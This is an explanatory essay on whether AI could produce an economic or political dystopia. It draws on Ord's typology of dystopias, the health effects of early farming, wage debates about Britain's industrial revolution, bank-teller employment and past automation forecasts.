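# AI, dystopian futures and the lessons of past technological change

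## What is a dystopia, and which historical patterns might AI break?

Public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) has largely concerned machines that escape human control. Other arguments assume that AI does what its owners want, and that the danger comes from how people and organisations use it. Firms compete, states arm against one another, managers look for savings and households change their habits. On this view, these ordinary pressures could together lead a society into a bad condition that nobody planned and that it cannot leave. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes the problem as "not AI vs Humans, but rather Humans vs Humans in the wake of AI".

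The usual reply is that power looms, electricity and computers also alarmed people, and the worst of what they feared did not happen. Carvalho grants that earlier waves of automation did not end in mass unemployment and misery, and he presents his scenario as a tail risk, an outcome that is unlikely but so harmful that it deserves attention. How reassuring this history is depends on what happened in those earlier cases, and on whether the causes that led to a good outcome then would still operate with AI.

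### Dystopia, extinction, collapse and bad times

A dystopia is a society that survives but holds little of what makes life good for the people in it. In the House of Commons in 1868, John Stuart Mill called the makers of the government's Irish land policy "dys-topians" because what they favoured was too bad to be practicable. Early dystopian fiction also attacked political programmes, according to the SF Encyclopedia, and soon fear of technology became a theme too. The encyclopedia suggests that the first technological dystopia was E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", from 1909.

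Writers on existential risk, the risk that humanity loses its long-term prospects, use the word more strictly. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by which outcome becomes permanent. Humans may go extinct, they may survive without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or civilisation may remain intact "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, illustrates the last two. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, a much smaller population might live at subsistence level and never rebuild advanced technology, which would be collapse. If advanced technology instead let a totalitarian regime take permanent control of the world, and most people led wretched lives, that would be a dystopia even if the power stations and factories still ran well.

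A dystopia can leave everyone alive, so counting deaths could miss it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful agency as separate aspects of a future, which need not be measured on the same scale. The outcomes it lists range from recoverable disruption to extinction, with irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment in between. Disempowerment overlaps with dystopia but is not identical to it, because people without power could in principle live well under a benevolent master. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) takes as a premise that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be a catastrophe, but concedes that someone could question this.

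An unrecoverable dystopia is one that people cannot escape. A dictatorship that falls after twenty years does enormous harm, and so does a generation of falling wages, but people can recover from both. Greaves points out that if a regime used AI to take over the world, an observer writing shortly afterwards could not know that its rule would last, even if it looked certain to. If the regime later fell, the takeover would turn out not to have destroyed most of the future's value. People at the time can only estimate the odds of escape. Anyone who predicts a permanent dystopia therefore needs to explain why voters, reformers, rebels and rival states would all fail to end it.

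Moral theories differ on how much good a world must lack to be a dystopia. *Dystopia*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines the term as "a civilization devoid of most value". The entry notes that a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, might call a world a dystopia even if everyone in it forever enjoyed the life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, because it would fall far short of what humanity could have reached. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* makes a similar comparison, with one simple test being whether the best future still possible is worth only a small fraction of the best one possible before.

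Arguments about AI, wages and political power seldom need such a demanding test. In the futures they describe, most people would be poor or without influence, and their lives would look bad on almost any moral view. A diminished world whose people are contented is harder to judge, and the judgment depends heavily on the choice of theory.

### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias into three kinds by how many of the people living in them want them: undesired (almost nobody), enforced (some) and desired (most).

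A race to cut costs could produce an undesired dystopia, one that people build even though they all dislike it. In its guide to Ord's book, Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, gives the example of competition for the lowest costs and highest income that leaves most of the population in bleak conditions on extremely low wages. A firm that pays well must charge more than a rival that pays badly, so it loses customers and lowers its wages to win them back. The rival then lowers its own. Every owner might prefer that all of them paid decently, but an owner who does so alone goes out of business. Each owner's choice is individually rational but collectively irrational, as the EA Forum entry says, and the condition persists because nobody can escape it alone. Guive Assadi's "evolutionary future", a future that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen, is another example.

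George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard picture of an enforced dystopia. A small ruling party imposes its order on everyone else through surveillance, propaganda and terror. It also designs a language, Newspeak, in which people cannot express dissent. Unlike the firms in the cost race, Orwell's rulers want the world they have and have the means to keep it. The EA Forum entry offers North Korea as an arguable real case, though a local one. Other countries are a source of pressure on the regime and a point of comparison, and a world government would have neither.

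Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* illustrates a desired dystopia. Its society sorts people into classes before birth, conditions them to like their station and gives them a drug for any remaining unhappiness. In the television version, as Shortform describes it, the characters believe they have reached the height of happiness because they know of nothing better. Most of Huxley's characters would vote to keep their world, but the state conditioned them to want it, so the dystopia is also partly enforced. Ord classifies societies by who wants them once they exist, not by how people came to want them.

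Huxley's and Orwell's novels are the two best-known dystopias. Claeys (2010) notes in *The origins of dystopia* that many people in the period behind these novels saw the remaking of society and the biological improvement of human beings as hopeful as well as threatening. A society may therefore move towards dystopia while many of its members believe it is making progress.

The distinction is useful because each kind of dystopia has a different way out. People caught in a cost race need an agreement that binds all the competitors, while people under an enforced order need to remove or restrain their rulers. In a desired dystopia, hardly anyone wants to leave, and the few who do must first persuade the rest that something is missing.

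### When a social trend meets a technology

A social trend and a technology combine when together they cause harm that neither would cause alone. For example, managers at a call centre may have wanted to cut the payroll for years because cheaper rivals are taking their business. As long as only people can do the work, the managers can dismiss only so many before calls go unanswered. A call centre that acquires software able to take the calls, but is under no pressure to cut the payroll, might keep its staff and shorten the queue or the working week. With both the pressure and the software, managers have a reason to dismiss most of the staff and the ability to do it. Once one company has done so, its competitors have a stronger reason to follow.

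Some of the cost of that decision falls on people who had no say in it, such as the shopkeepers who served the dismissed workers and the taxpayers who fund the workers' benefits. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. (A beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard creates a beneficial one.) Because managers do not pay the external costs, a decision that makes sense for their firm can still leave society worse off.

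This route to a bad future differs from the one most familiar in discussions of AI risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" route, in which an abrupt event ends humanity or ruins its prospects, with an accumulative one, in which smaller social harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. An accumulative disaster is harder to notice because no single day has to look like the disaster. The claim that one is under way is also harder to test, because we could see the same real but limited harms even if no threshold existed.

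The combination of a trend and a technology also doesn't determine the outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual AI-risk scenarios, stresses that people interpret technologies and steer them through institutions and organised action. It cites Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), which argues that even the development of weapons is not inevitable and that people can resist the historical forces around it. In the call-centre example, a union contract or customers who insist on speaking to a person could slow the dismissals. Anyone who predicts dystopia has to show that such resistance would be too weak or too late.

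### Four historical patterns

The earlier cases that matter most are general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which people use across most of the economy and which prompt further inventions. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists three features of such technologies and finds all three in AI: broad application across industries, continuous improvement and strong complementarity with other innovations. Complementarity means that each invention makes the others more useful, as railways did for steam engines.

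Even if AI belongs to this class, it may not follow the same course. Makrehchi (2025) asks whether AI will follow an established pattern, as electricity and computing did, or bring a "singularity", a break after which familiar trends and tools of government could quickly become obsolete. But AI could break some historical patterns and not others. Those who take comfort from history rely on at least four separate ones: new work has replaced old work, living standards have eventually risen, technologies have spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and ordinary people have gained political influence as their work became more valuable.

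Britain's industrial revolution replaced work on a large scale. Carvalho, citing the historian Nicholas Crafts, reports that agriculture's share of male employment fell from 61.2% to 28.6% between 1700 and 1840, while industry's rose from 18.5% to 47.3%. In Carvalho's account of the longer history, machines took over manual tasks that people were not especially good at, and people moved up to tasks that require intelligence.

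To break this pattern, AI would have to take not only a great many existing jobs, as earlier machines did, but also the new tasks that displaced workers would otherwise move up to, leaving them no work for which an employer would pay a living wage. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human work as well as people or more cheaply. Definitions vary, and Carvalho uses the term for a model that performs as well as any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A system could meet that standard while people still laid bricks and lifted patients, and AI could not take those manual jobs until capable robots arrived.

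The pattern of rising living standards concerns what people can consume and how well they live, whether or not they keep a particular job. One useful measure is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital such as machines, land and company shares. A falling labour share does not by itself make workers poorer. If a country's income doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, workers' total income still rises from 60 to 100. If the share fell to 20% instead, their income would drop to 40 despite the doubling of national income.

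This pattern would break if that last case became permanent, with output growing while most people's lives got worse and never recovered. The phrase "in the end" allows for long delays, so a bad decade or two would not refute the pattern, though it might ruin the people who lived through it. Carvalho also reports the main lesson of Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's history *Power and Progress* (2023), that technical progress does not automatically produce shared prosperity. Whether wages rise depends on workers' power to bargain and strike, and on whether a machine replaces workers or makes them more productive. Having a job therefore does not guarantee a good standard of living, and losing one does not rule it out. People might keep their jobs at miserable pay, or lose them and live comfortably on public payments.

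General-purpose technologies spread slowly by nature. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) draws on research by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who found in 1995 that the impact of such technologies depends on complementary innovation across many sectors. It also cites Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who argue that the gains may not appear in productivity statistics at first, because firms must redesign their processes and reorganise work before they benefit. This delay disappoints investors but gives schools, courts and legislatures time to respond.

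AI would break the pattern if it changed work and power faster than institutions could correct the damage. One reason it might, according to *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025), is that farming and industry first transformed particular sectors and regions, whereas AI is reaching virtually all industries at once over existing digital networks. Carvalho notes that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, gained 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022. But whether AI breaks the pattern depends on how fast organisations rebuild themselves around it, and a person can open an account without changing how a hospital runs. It also depends on how fast institutions respond, since a fast-moving technology would do less harm to a society that could legislate quickly.

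The remaining pattern is political. Carvalho argues that the industrial revolution avoided catastrophe partly because of drastic reforms, including universal suffrage and the welfare state. He says ordinary people had influence for two reasons. One was the threat of socialist revolution, which governments tried to prevent with pensions, unemployment insurance and public education. The other was mutual dependence, because owners of capital needed workers and states drew their productive and military strength from their populations.

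To break this pattern, AI would have to stop a country's wealth and military strength from depending on the number and skill of its people. Citizens could then keep every formal right, including the vote, while governments and employers lost little by ignoring them. The most general form of this fear is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation step by step.

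## Did earlier technological revolutions improve the lives of those who lived through them?

Living standards can rise in the long run even if a new technology makes life worse for most people alive when it arrives. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that farming and industry harmed the vast majority of the people they affected first, even though both eventually brought great benefits. On this view, anyone who expects AI to resemble earlier technologies should also expect a bad period, perhaps one lasting generations. The argument rests mainly on two cases, the adoption of farming and the industrialisation of Britain.

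### How farming spread

Farming replaced foraging slowly. In South Asia, according to *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India*, people were growing crops at Mehrgarh, in present-day Pakistan, about 8,500 years ago, but food production did not become the main way of life in the fertile north until about 4,000 years ago. Most of the change predates written records, so researchers rely heavily on skeletons. Children who eat badly or are often ill may grow into shorter adults, so a fall in average height suggests that childhood became harder.

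*Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declines in height in 14 separate analyses, from Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* reports an especially steep drop in South Asia, of about 9 centimetres for men. Several studies also find more signs of poor nutrition and infectious disease in farmers' bones, according to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*.

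Diet and settlement probably both contributed. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, early farmers ate a narrower range of nutrients than foragers and faced a higher risk of famine, and their settled life exposed them to more infections. They lived in larger groups, with poor sanitation and in close contact with animals. They may also have had less rest. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who combine foraging with farming, people who farm more have less sedentary leisure.

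In some regions, though, height stayed the same or increased after the transition to farming, and in others it rose slightly before a long decline. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a "mosaic" in which foragers and farmers often differed less than older studies suggested. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found impaired growth followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. The LessWrong post's claim of "around ten thousand years of greatly worsened health and lifespans" is therefore too sweeping, although it has the direction of change right for many regions.

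Even if farming made people shorter and sicker, it spread, mainly because it fed more people from the same land. Settled women also had children at shorter intervals, so farming populations grew faster. Suppose that a valley can support 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. Even if each farmer is less healthy than each forager, the farmers have ten times as many people to occupy and defend the best land. Foragers can retreat to poorer land or take up farming themselves, and if they farm, their numbers grow too. After a few generations the population cannot go back to foraging, because it would feed only a tenth of them.

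This outcome could have come about without anyone choosing it. A family that planted a little more grain after a bad season was probably acting sensibly, and so were its neighbours. One reader of the LessWrong post at first defended farming as worthwhile for individuals because it brought more security and more family, but withdrew the defence after considering that each step could have been rational even though the final outcome was much worse. Few people would have noticed the decline as it happened. Where it took many generations, a farmer had no memory of foraging to compare with his own life.

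### Wages and output in industrial Britain

Britain's industrial revolution was fast enough for workers to notice. Friedrich Engels described their misery in 1845, and the economic historian Robert Allen later gave the name "Engels' pause" to the decades when output per worker grew much faster than wages. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 could have spent their whole working life in this period. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

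Allen attributes both the pause and its end to the supply of capital. The new inventions let each worker produce more, but only with more machines, factories and railways, and more houses for the people who moved to the towns. Employers could not easily make up for a lack of equipment by hiring more workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Allen puts at about 0.2 for 1810. At that value, a 10% change in the cost of labour relative to capital changes the ratio of capital to labour that firms use by only about 2%.

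Capital was therefore scarce, and its owners could earn more from it. The gross rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Workers on average saved nothing, so investment had to come from property owners. Allen estimates that they invested about 20% of profits and 14% of land rents:

investment as a share of income = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share

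As income shifted from wages and rents to profits, the country invested more. With Allen's income shares for the 1780s and the 1850s, the formula gives a rise in investment from about 7.5% to nearly 10% of national income. The inequality held wages down, but it also paid for the investment that let the stock of capital catch up with the new technology by mid-century. As a result, wages began to grow with productivity.

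Allen tested the model by simulation. He set it up using only the income shares of 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes in between. When he removed population growth, the pause nearly disappeared, since the country no longer had to equip and house so many more workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth alone cannot explain the pause. *Considering the Counterfactual* (2021), however, attributes the very slow growth of wages largely to demographic shocks.

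Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, also considers what would have happened otherwise. The population was growing much faster than the earlier economy could have supported at constant wages. He estimates that, if earlier patterns had continued, this growth would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820. Instead, wages rose slightly, which is a much better result when compared with that estimated fall than with the growth of output.

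### The dispute over wages

The size of the pause depends on the wage series. Crafts corrects Allen's figure for output growth from 46% to 39%, and it is 38% in newer data. Wage estimates for the same sixty years differ far more than these.

| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | Wages rose about a third as much as output per worker |
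| Allen | 18% | Wages rose about half as much |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | Incomes nearly kept up, probably because people worked more days |
| Clark | 46.5% | Wages outran output, and workers gained most |

Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, also adjusted earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living was less than 15% higher in the 1850s than in the 1780s. Gregory Clark reached his much more optimistic result with a new consumer price index. In *Pessimism preserved* (2007), Allen compared this index with Feinstein's, combined the best components of each and got a result close to Feinstein's. He adds that even Clark's figures show a pause in wage growth, though a milder one.

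Earlier researchers usually estimated yearly incomes by multiplying a day's wage by 250, although nobody knew how many days people worked. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) instead used 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, and found higher incomes during industrialisation than the older method implies. However, they also estimate that the working year had grown from fewer than 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300. A labourer who earns 30% more by working 30% more days can buy more, but his daily pay has not risen.

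Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the more optimistic series. His disagreement with Allen is about how national income was divided. Allen estimates that labour's share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth. Crafts finds that it was 61% in 1770 and 60% in 1860, after a dip around 1800. Profits rose from 17% to 31% of income, but mainly at the expense of landowners.

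The difference comes from prices. Workers' purchasing power depends on their wages relative to the price of food, rent and other things they consume, while their share of output depends on their wages relative to the price of everything the country produces. British factories made cotton cloth cheaper and exported much of it, so the price of output fell relative to workers' cost of living. Workers could therefore keep nearly the same share of national income while their purchasing power lagged behind production. Purchasing power matters more for judging how people lived, and even in Crafts's figures it grew by 27% between 1770 and 1840 while output per worker grew by 44%.

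### Weavers, cities and health

Mechanisation also ruined some people, which averages conceal. Spinning machines made thread cheap and increased the demand for handloom weavers. Crafts gives their weekly pay as 75 pence in 1770 and 276 pence in 1805. Then the power loom mechanised weaving too, and by 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Kishtainy (2025) recounts in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that Engels found handloom weavers in Manchester working 18 hours a day and barely surviving.

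Wages don't measure living conditions. Britain built its industrial cities cheaply, and the LessWrong post points to pollution, disease and a mid-century rise in mortality, especially among children. Historians call the higher death rate in towns the urban penalty. Better sanitation later reduced it, after John Snow traced a source of cholera in 1854 and London built its sewers. Wages had begun to grow while many towns were still deadly, which makes it harder to say when living standards recovered.

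Evidence on height supports the same conclusion but is less secure. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found from the records of military recruits that men born around the middle of the century were shorter than men born a few decades earlier. Other historians distrust recruits as a sample, because tall and healthy men may avoid a volunteer army when civilian jobs pay well.

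A modest gain in average income could easily have been too small to offset all this. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* calculates that the poorest 65% would have gained nothing from rising average income if their share of income had fallen to 86% of its 1790 level. Pollution, crowding and child labour would be additional harms. The evidence supports the view that many industrial workers gained little or lost for decades. It doesn't show that most people in Britain became poorer, and none of the main wage series shows real wages falling between 1780 and 1840.

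### Did workers' power bring the gains?

In Allen's model, the pause ends because owners accumulate enough capital. Acemoglu and Johnson give politics a much larger role in *Power and Progress*. They argue that wages rise with productivity only when technology makes additional workers more useful to employers, for instance by giving them new tasks, and when workers have a way to claim part of the gain, such as unions, the vote or the possibility of a better job elsewhere. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, made growing cotton far more profitable in the American South, but enslaved people got none of the profit.

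On this account, British workers did badly at first because many machines replaced them and they had little power. Unions were illegal until 1824, and most working men could not vote. Later in the century, railways and other industries created new kinds of work, while unions and wider voting rights helped workers get higher pay and safer conditions. Kishtainy draws a similar conclusion for AI. Software for individual tuition, for example, could lead schools to employ more teachers, and he argues that governments can influence the kinds of technology that companies develop.

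Allen's model reproduces the rise in wages after 1840 without including unions or voting rights, so political reform may not have been necessary for that rise. The model's good fit does not rule out a role for reform, however, and the model leaves out factory laws and sewers, which improved lives in ways that wages do not measure. It also depends on the assumption that capital and labour are hard to substitute for each other. New capital raised wages because it needed workers to operate it, so investment in machines that need no operators would not have the same effect.

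In 2019, Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo used the industrial revolution as an example of technology that reduced labour's share of income for a long time. Crafts disagrees, replying that economists who want such an example "must look elsewhere". Machines ruined the weavers, but textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers even in 1851, and steam power added almost nothing to national productivity before 1830. If he is right, wages grew slowly more because the whole economy grew slowly than because income shifted from workers to factory owners.

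Choosing technologies for the sake of workers is also difficult in practice. In 1790 mechanical spinning looked excellent for weavers, and few could have known that mechanical weaving would follow. A government trying to protect weavers might well have encouraged the wrong machine. The argument about bargaining power avoids this difficulty, since unions and elections let people respond to harm that nobody predicted.

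### Are harmful transitions normal?

The histories of farming and industry give the LessWrong post some support, farming more than industry. Its author also asked for the five largest technological transformations from ChatGPT, which listed farming, industry, writing, iron-working, and a combination of electricity, computing and telecommunications. The author then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most of the people it affected in the near term, and ChatGPT gave one for all five. The author admits that this was a leading question, and an earlier, neutral version had produced only benefits. The answers therefore show that someone can make a case against each technology, but not that the harm outweighed the good.

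The author accepts vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control as exceptions, and refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles may be others. The proposed explanation is that some inventions directly benefit the people who use them, while those that change production or coordination tend to benefit the powerful first and disrupt everyone else's lives. This is plausible, but it does not settle which group AI belongs to. The same system could help patients by finding a new drug, as vaccines did, or replace a company's clerks, as power looms replaced hand weavers.

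One reader also objected that electricity and telecommunications were much smoother transitions, which immediately benefited the people who got connected. The author conceded that electrification was arguable but considered it a smaller revolution, and worried more about the effects of the internet and smartphones on mental health. The same reader noted that deaths had exceeded births in cities since Roman times and that child labour was already normal before industrialisation, so industry may have continued old harms as well as created new ones. Another reader compared AI to oil, which has damaged countries with weak institutions but not Norway. The author replied that oil is a smaller part of Norway's economy, but agreed that institutions matter and that regulation had ended the worst industrial abuses.

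With so few cases, any estimate of how often transitions hurt people, or for how long, is rough. The author estimates that the bad period lasted 10,000 years for farming and about 100 for industry, and suggests that it might be much shorter for AI. Two cases are too few to establish such a trend, and a short period could still include a war or an epidemic that kills millions. The author gives odds of two to one that, if people who favour radical technological change agree in 2040 that superintelligent AI has brought at least a moderately good future, there will also be wide agreement that some earlier period was clearly bad on balance. Whether farming and industry are the right comparison for AI is a separate question.

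The post is more convincing when it argues that early results tell us little. It notes that AI has so far had little effect on overall employment, but treats this as very weak evidence about what comes later. Farming first brought more food, and industry first brought jobs and cheap goods. Mechanisation would have looked good for the weavers in 1805, when their wages had more than tripled within a generation, but 25 years later the whole gain had gone.

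## Why has automation not made human labour worthless, and could AI do so?

The power loom ruined Britain's handloom weavers, but neither it nor two centuries of later machines left the country without work. Kishtainy points out that if each machine subtracted jobs from a fixed stock, only a dwindling number of workers would now be left, doing fewer and fewer activities. Whether AI could make human labour worthless when the loom and the computer did not depends on what replaced the lost work, and on whether AI could do that too.

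### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Many economists now analyse automation by task rather than by job. A nurse takes temperatures, lifts patients, fills in forms and calms relatives, and a machine may take over the forms but none of the other tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use this approach in *Automation and New Tasks* to explain why technology sometimes raises demand for workers and sometimes lowers it.

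When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people to do it. This displacement reduces labour's share of income. But the machine also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more of the product or spend what they save on something else. Higher productivity therefore increases the demand for people in the tasks that machines cannot do. Technology may also create new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, such as the work of telephone operators and software designers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement, and it raises both the demand for labour and labour's share of income.

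Suppose a country has an income of 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. Machines then take over a third of the workers' tasks, and the share of income paid in wages (the labour share) falls from 60% to 40%. If the machines raise national income to 120, wages fall to 48. Higher productivity alone would bring wages back to 60 only if income reached 150. But if new tasks for workers raise the labour share to 55%, wages rise to 66 even with an income of 120.

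A machine that saves little money can be worse for workers than one that saves a lot. A self-service till that is barely cheaper than a cashier still replaces the cashier but adds almost nothing to the income that might pay for other work.

The model does not guarantee that the gains will match the losses. According to Kishtainy, displacement dominated early in the industrial revolution and reinstatement became stronger in the twentieth century. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. However, they infer the new tasks from industry-level data rather than observing them directly.

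### Counting new work

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) identify new work by tracking additions to the US Census Bureau's index of about 30,000 job titles. Clerks use the index to classify what people write about their occupations, and they add titles when new ones turn up. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. A title can be added long after the work begins. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census, but airplane designers did not get their own entry until 1950.

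The researchers compared editions of the index and found that most Americans now work in job specialties that appeared after 1940. Microeconomic Insights' *The race between automation and new work*, a summary by the same researchers, puts the share at about three-fifths of employment in 2018. A new title often marks a specialised version of an old trade, such as electrical work on solar panels, or a small niche that has grown, so this figure is not the share of workers doing something that nobody did in 1940. The share is much lower for a later starting date. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970.

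New work does not necessarily go to the people who lost the old work. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in factory and clerical jobs with middling pay. Since then it has appeared mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in badly paid services. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) finds that younger and more educated people do a disproportionate amount of new work. A typist who lost her job in 1990 could not easily become a software engineer and might have had to take a lower-paid job in a nail salon.

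To find out where new work comes from, the 2024 study compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. The researchers classed a patent as automation if it resembled workers' tasks, such as a machine that processes mail automatically and so resembles the work of mail handlers. They classed it as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, such as a method of strengthening fingernails, which resembles the service nail technicians provide. A patent could be both. Occupations exposed to augmentation gained new job titles and employment, while those exposed to automation lost employment and gained no new titles. The results held when the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict the later patents, which makes it more likely that the inventions caused the changes.

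The new work that offset automation came from other inventions and from rising demand, for instance due to changes in the age of the population, rather than from automation itself. If AI mostly automates work, the record since 1940 gives no reason to expect it to create replacement jobs by itself.

Automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than before, while the positive effect of augmentation has not grown. Autor and colleagues tentatively conclude that automation may be outpacing augmentation, but warn that their measures of exposure to innovation are too imprecise to settle the question.

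### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers are the best-known example of workers surviving automation. A Chemical Bank branch on Long Island installed the first American cash machine in 1969, and the country had about 100,000 by 1990, according to the Conversable Economist (2015), an economics blog. The machines took over one of the tellers' main tasks, yet the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School.

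The usual explanation, which the economist James Bessen popularised, is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. According to Finch Capital, an investment firm, the average urban branch in the United States went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%.

These figures support a weaker conclusion than people usually draw from them. Going from 100 branches with 20 tellers each to 143 branches with 13 each reduces the number of tellers from 2,000 to 1,859. The new branches made up for most of the lost jobs but not all, so something else must explain why the national total grew. In the same decades, American states relaxed their limits on bank branches, and banks would probably have opened many of the new ones even without cash machines.

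The growth then stopped. The Richmond Fed (2025), part of the US central bank, reports that the number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. Teller employment has dropped by nearly 30% since 2010, to just over 340,000, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its projections for 2018 to 2028, attributed the expected decline in teller jobs to online and mobile banking, which lets customers deposit cheques without visiting a branch.

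Oks (2026) argues in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that the cash machine took over one task in a branch that customers still visited, whereas the smartphone gave them less reason to visit. Anyone who checked too early would have thought tellers' jobs were safe, as they would have with weavers' jobs in 1805.

### Four forecasts that seemed to fail

John Maynard Keynes made the term "technological unemployment" famous in his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren". He meant unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes considered this a temporary problem. He predicted that within a century living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and that people might work about 15 hours a week. He was right about living standards in Britain and the United States,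 but full-time employees there still work more than twice the hours he expected. Contrary to his prediction, people took much of the gain as extra goods and services instead of leisure, and supplying these gave other people work.

In 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". It argued that computers and self-regulating machines would produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour, and that the government should guarantee everyone an income. Instead, American unemployment fell from about 5% that year to 3.5% in 1969, and employers added tens of millions of jobs in the following decades. The committee misjudged the timing, because the machines of 1964 could do very little, and it also did not account for the new tasks that would absorb displaced workers.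 A guaranteed income would be much more relevant if machines could do the new tasks too.

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, argued in 1983 that the role of workers would shrink and then disappear, as that of farm horses did after the tractor arrived. American employment has grown by more than half since 1983. Leontief set no firm date, so this growth is evidence against an early decline but does not refute his comparison. Whether the comparison holds depends on whether people have the limitations that made horses replaceable.

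In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They worked with machine-learning researchers to judge whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to extend these judgments to 702 occupations. The 47% was an estimate of what would be technically possible, but readers often misread it as a prediction of how many jobs would disappear. Total American employment has risen since 2013.

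Bank tellers are a good test of Frey and Osborne's method, which gave them a score of about 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The website New Bearings calculates that the number of tellers fell by about 43% between 2006 and 2024. The score was right about the direction of change, though it was not an estimate of how many teller jobs would disappear. The method's main weakness was to treat each occupation as a unit. A 2016 OECD paper by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the different tasks that people in the same occupation perform, and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. Even so, the two decades covered by Frey and Osborne's predictions do not end until 2033.

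### Why horses lost their work

At first, steam power increased the demand for horses. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, but they brought far more passengers and goods to stations, and horses carried them the last few miles. According to Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the number of working horses did not peak until 1901, at about 3.25 million. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over the short journeys and farm work, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses were left.

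Clark observes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage would not have paid for the horse's feed. An owner would have lost money by keeping a horse, even if a day's ploughing might have brought in a few pence.

Horses mostly pulled and carried things. Engines that did both more cheaply caused displacement without reinstatement, because horses had an advantage in hardly any other tasks apart from racing and recreation. People can do far more kinds of work and can learn new ones, and each earlier machine left most of their abilities unmatched. That is why comparing workers to horses has been wrong so far. This difference would not protect workers from AGI, however, because AGI would by definition match nearly all of their abilities.

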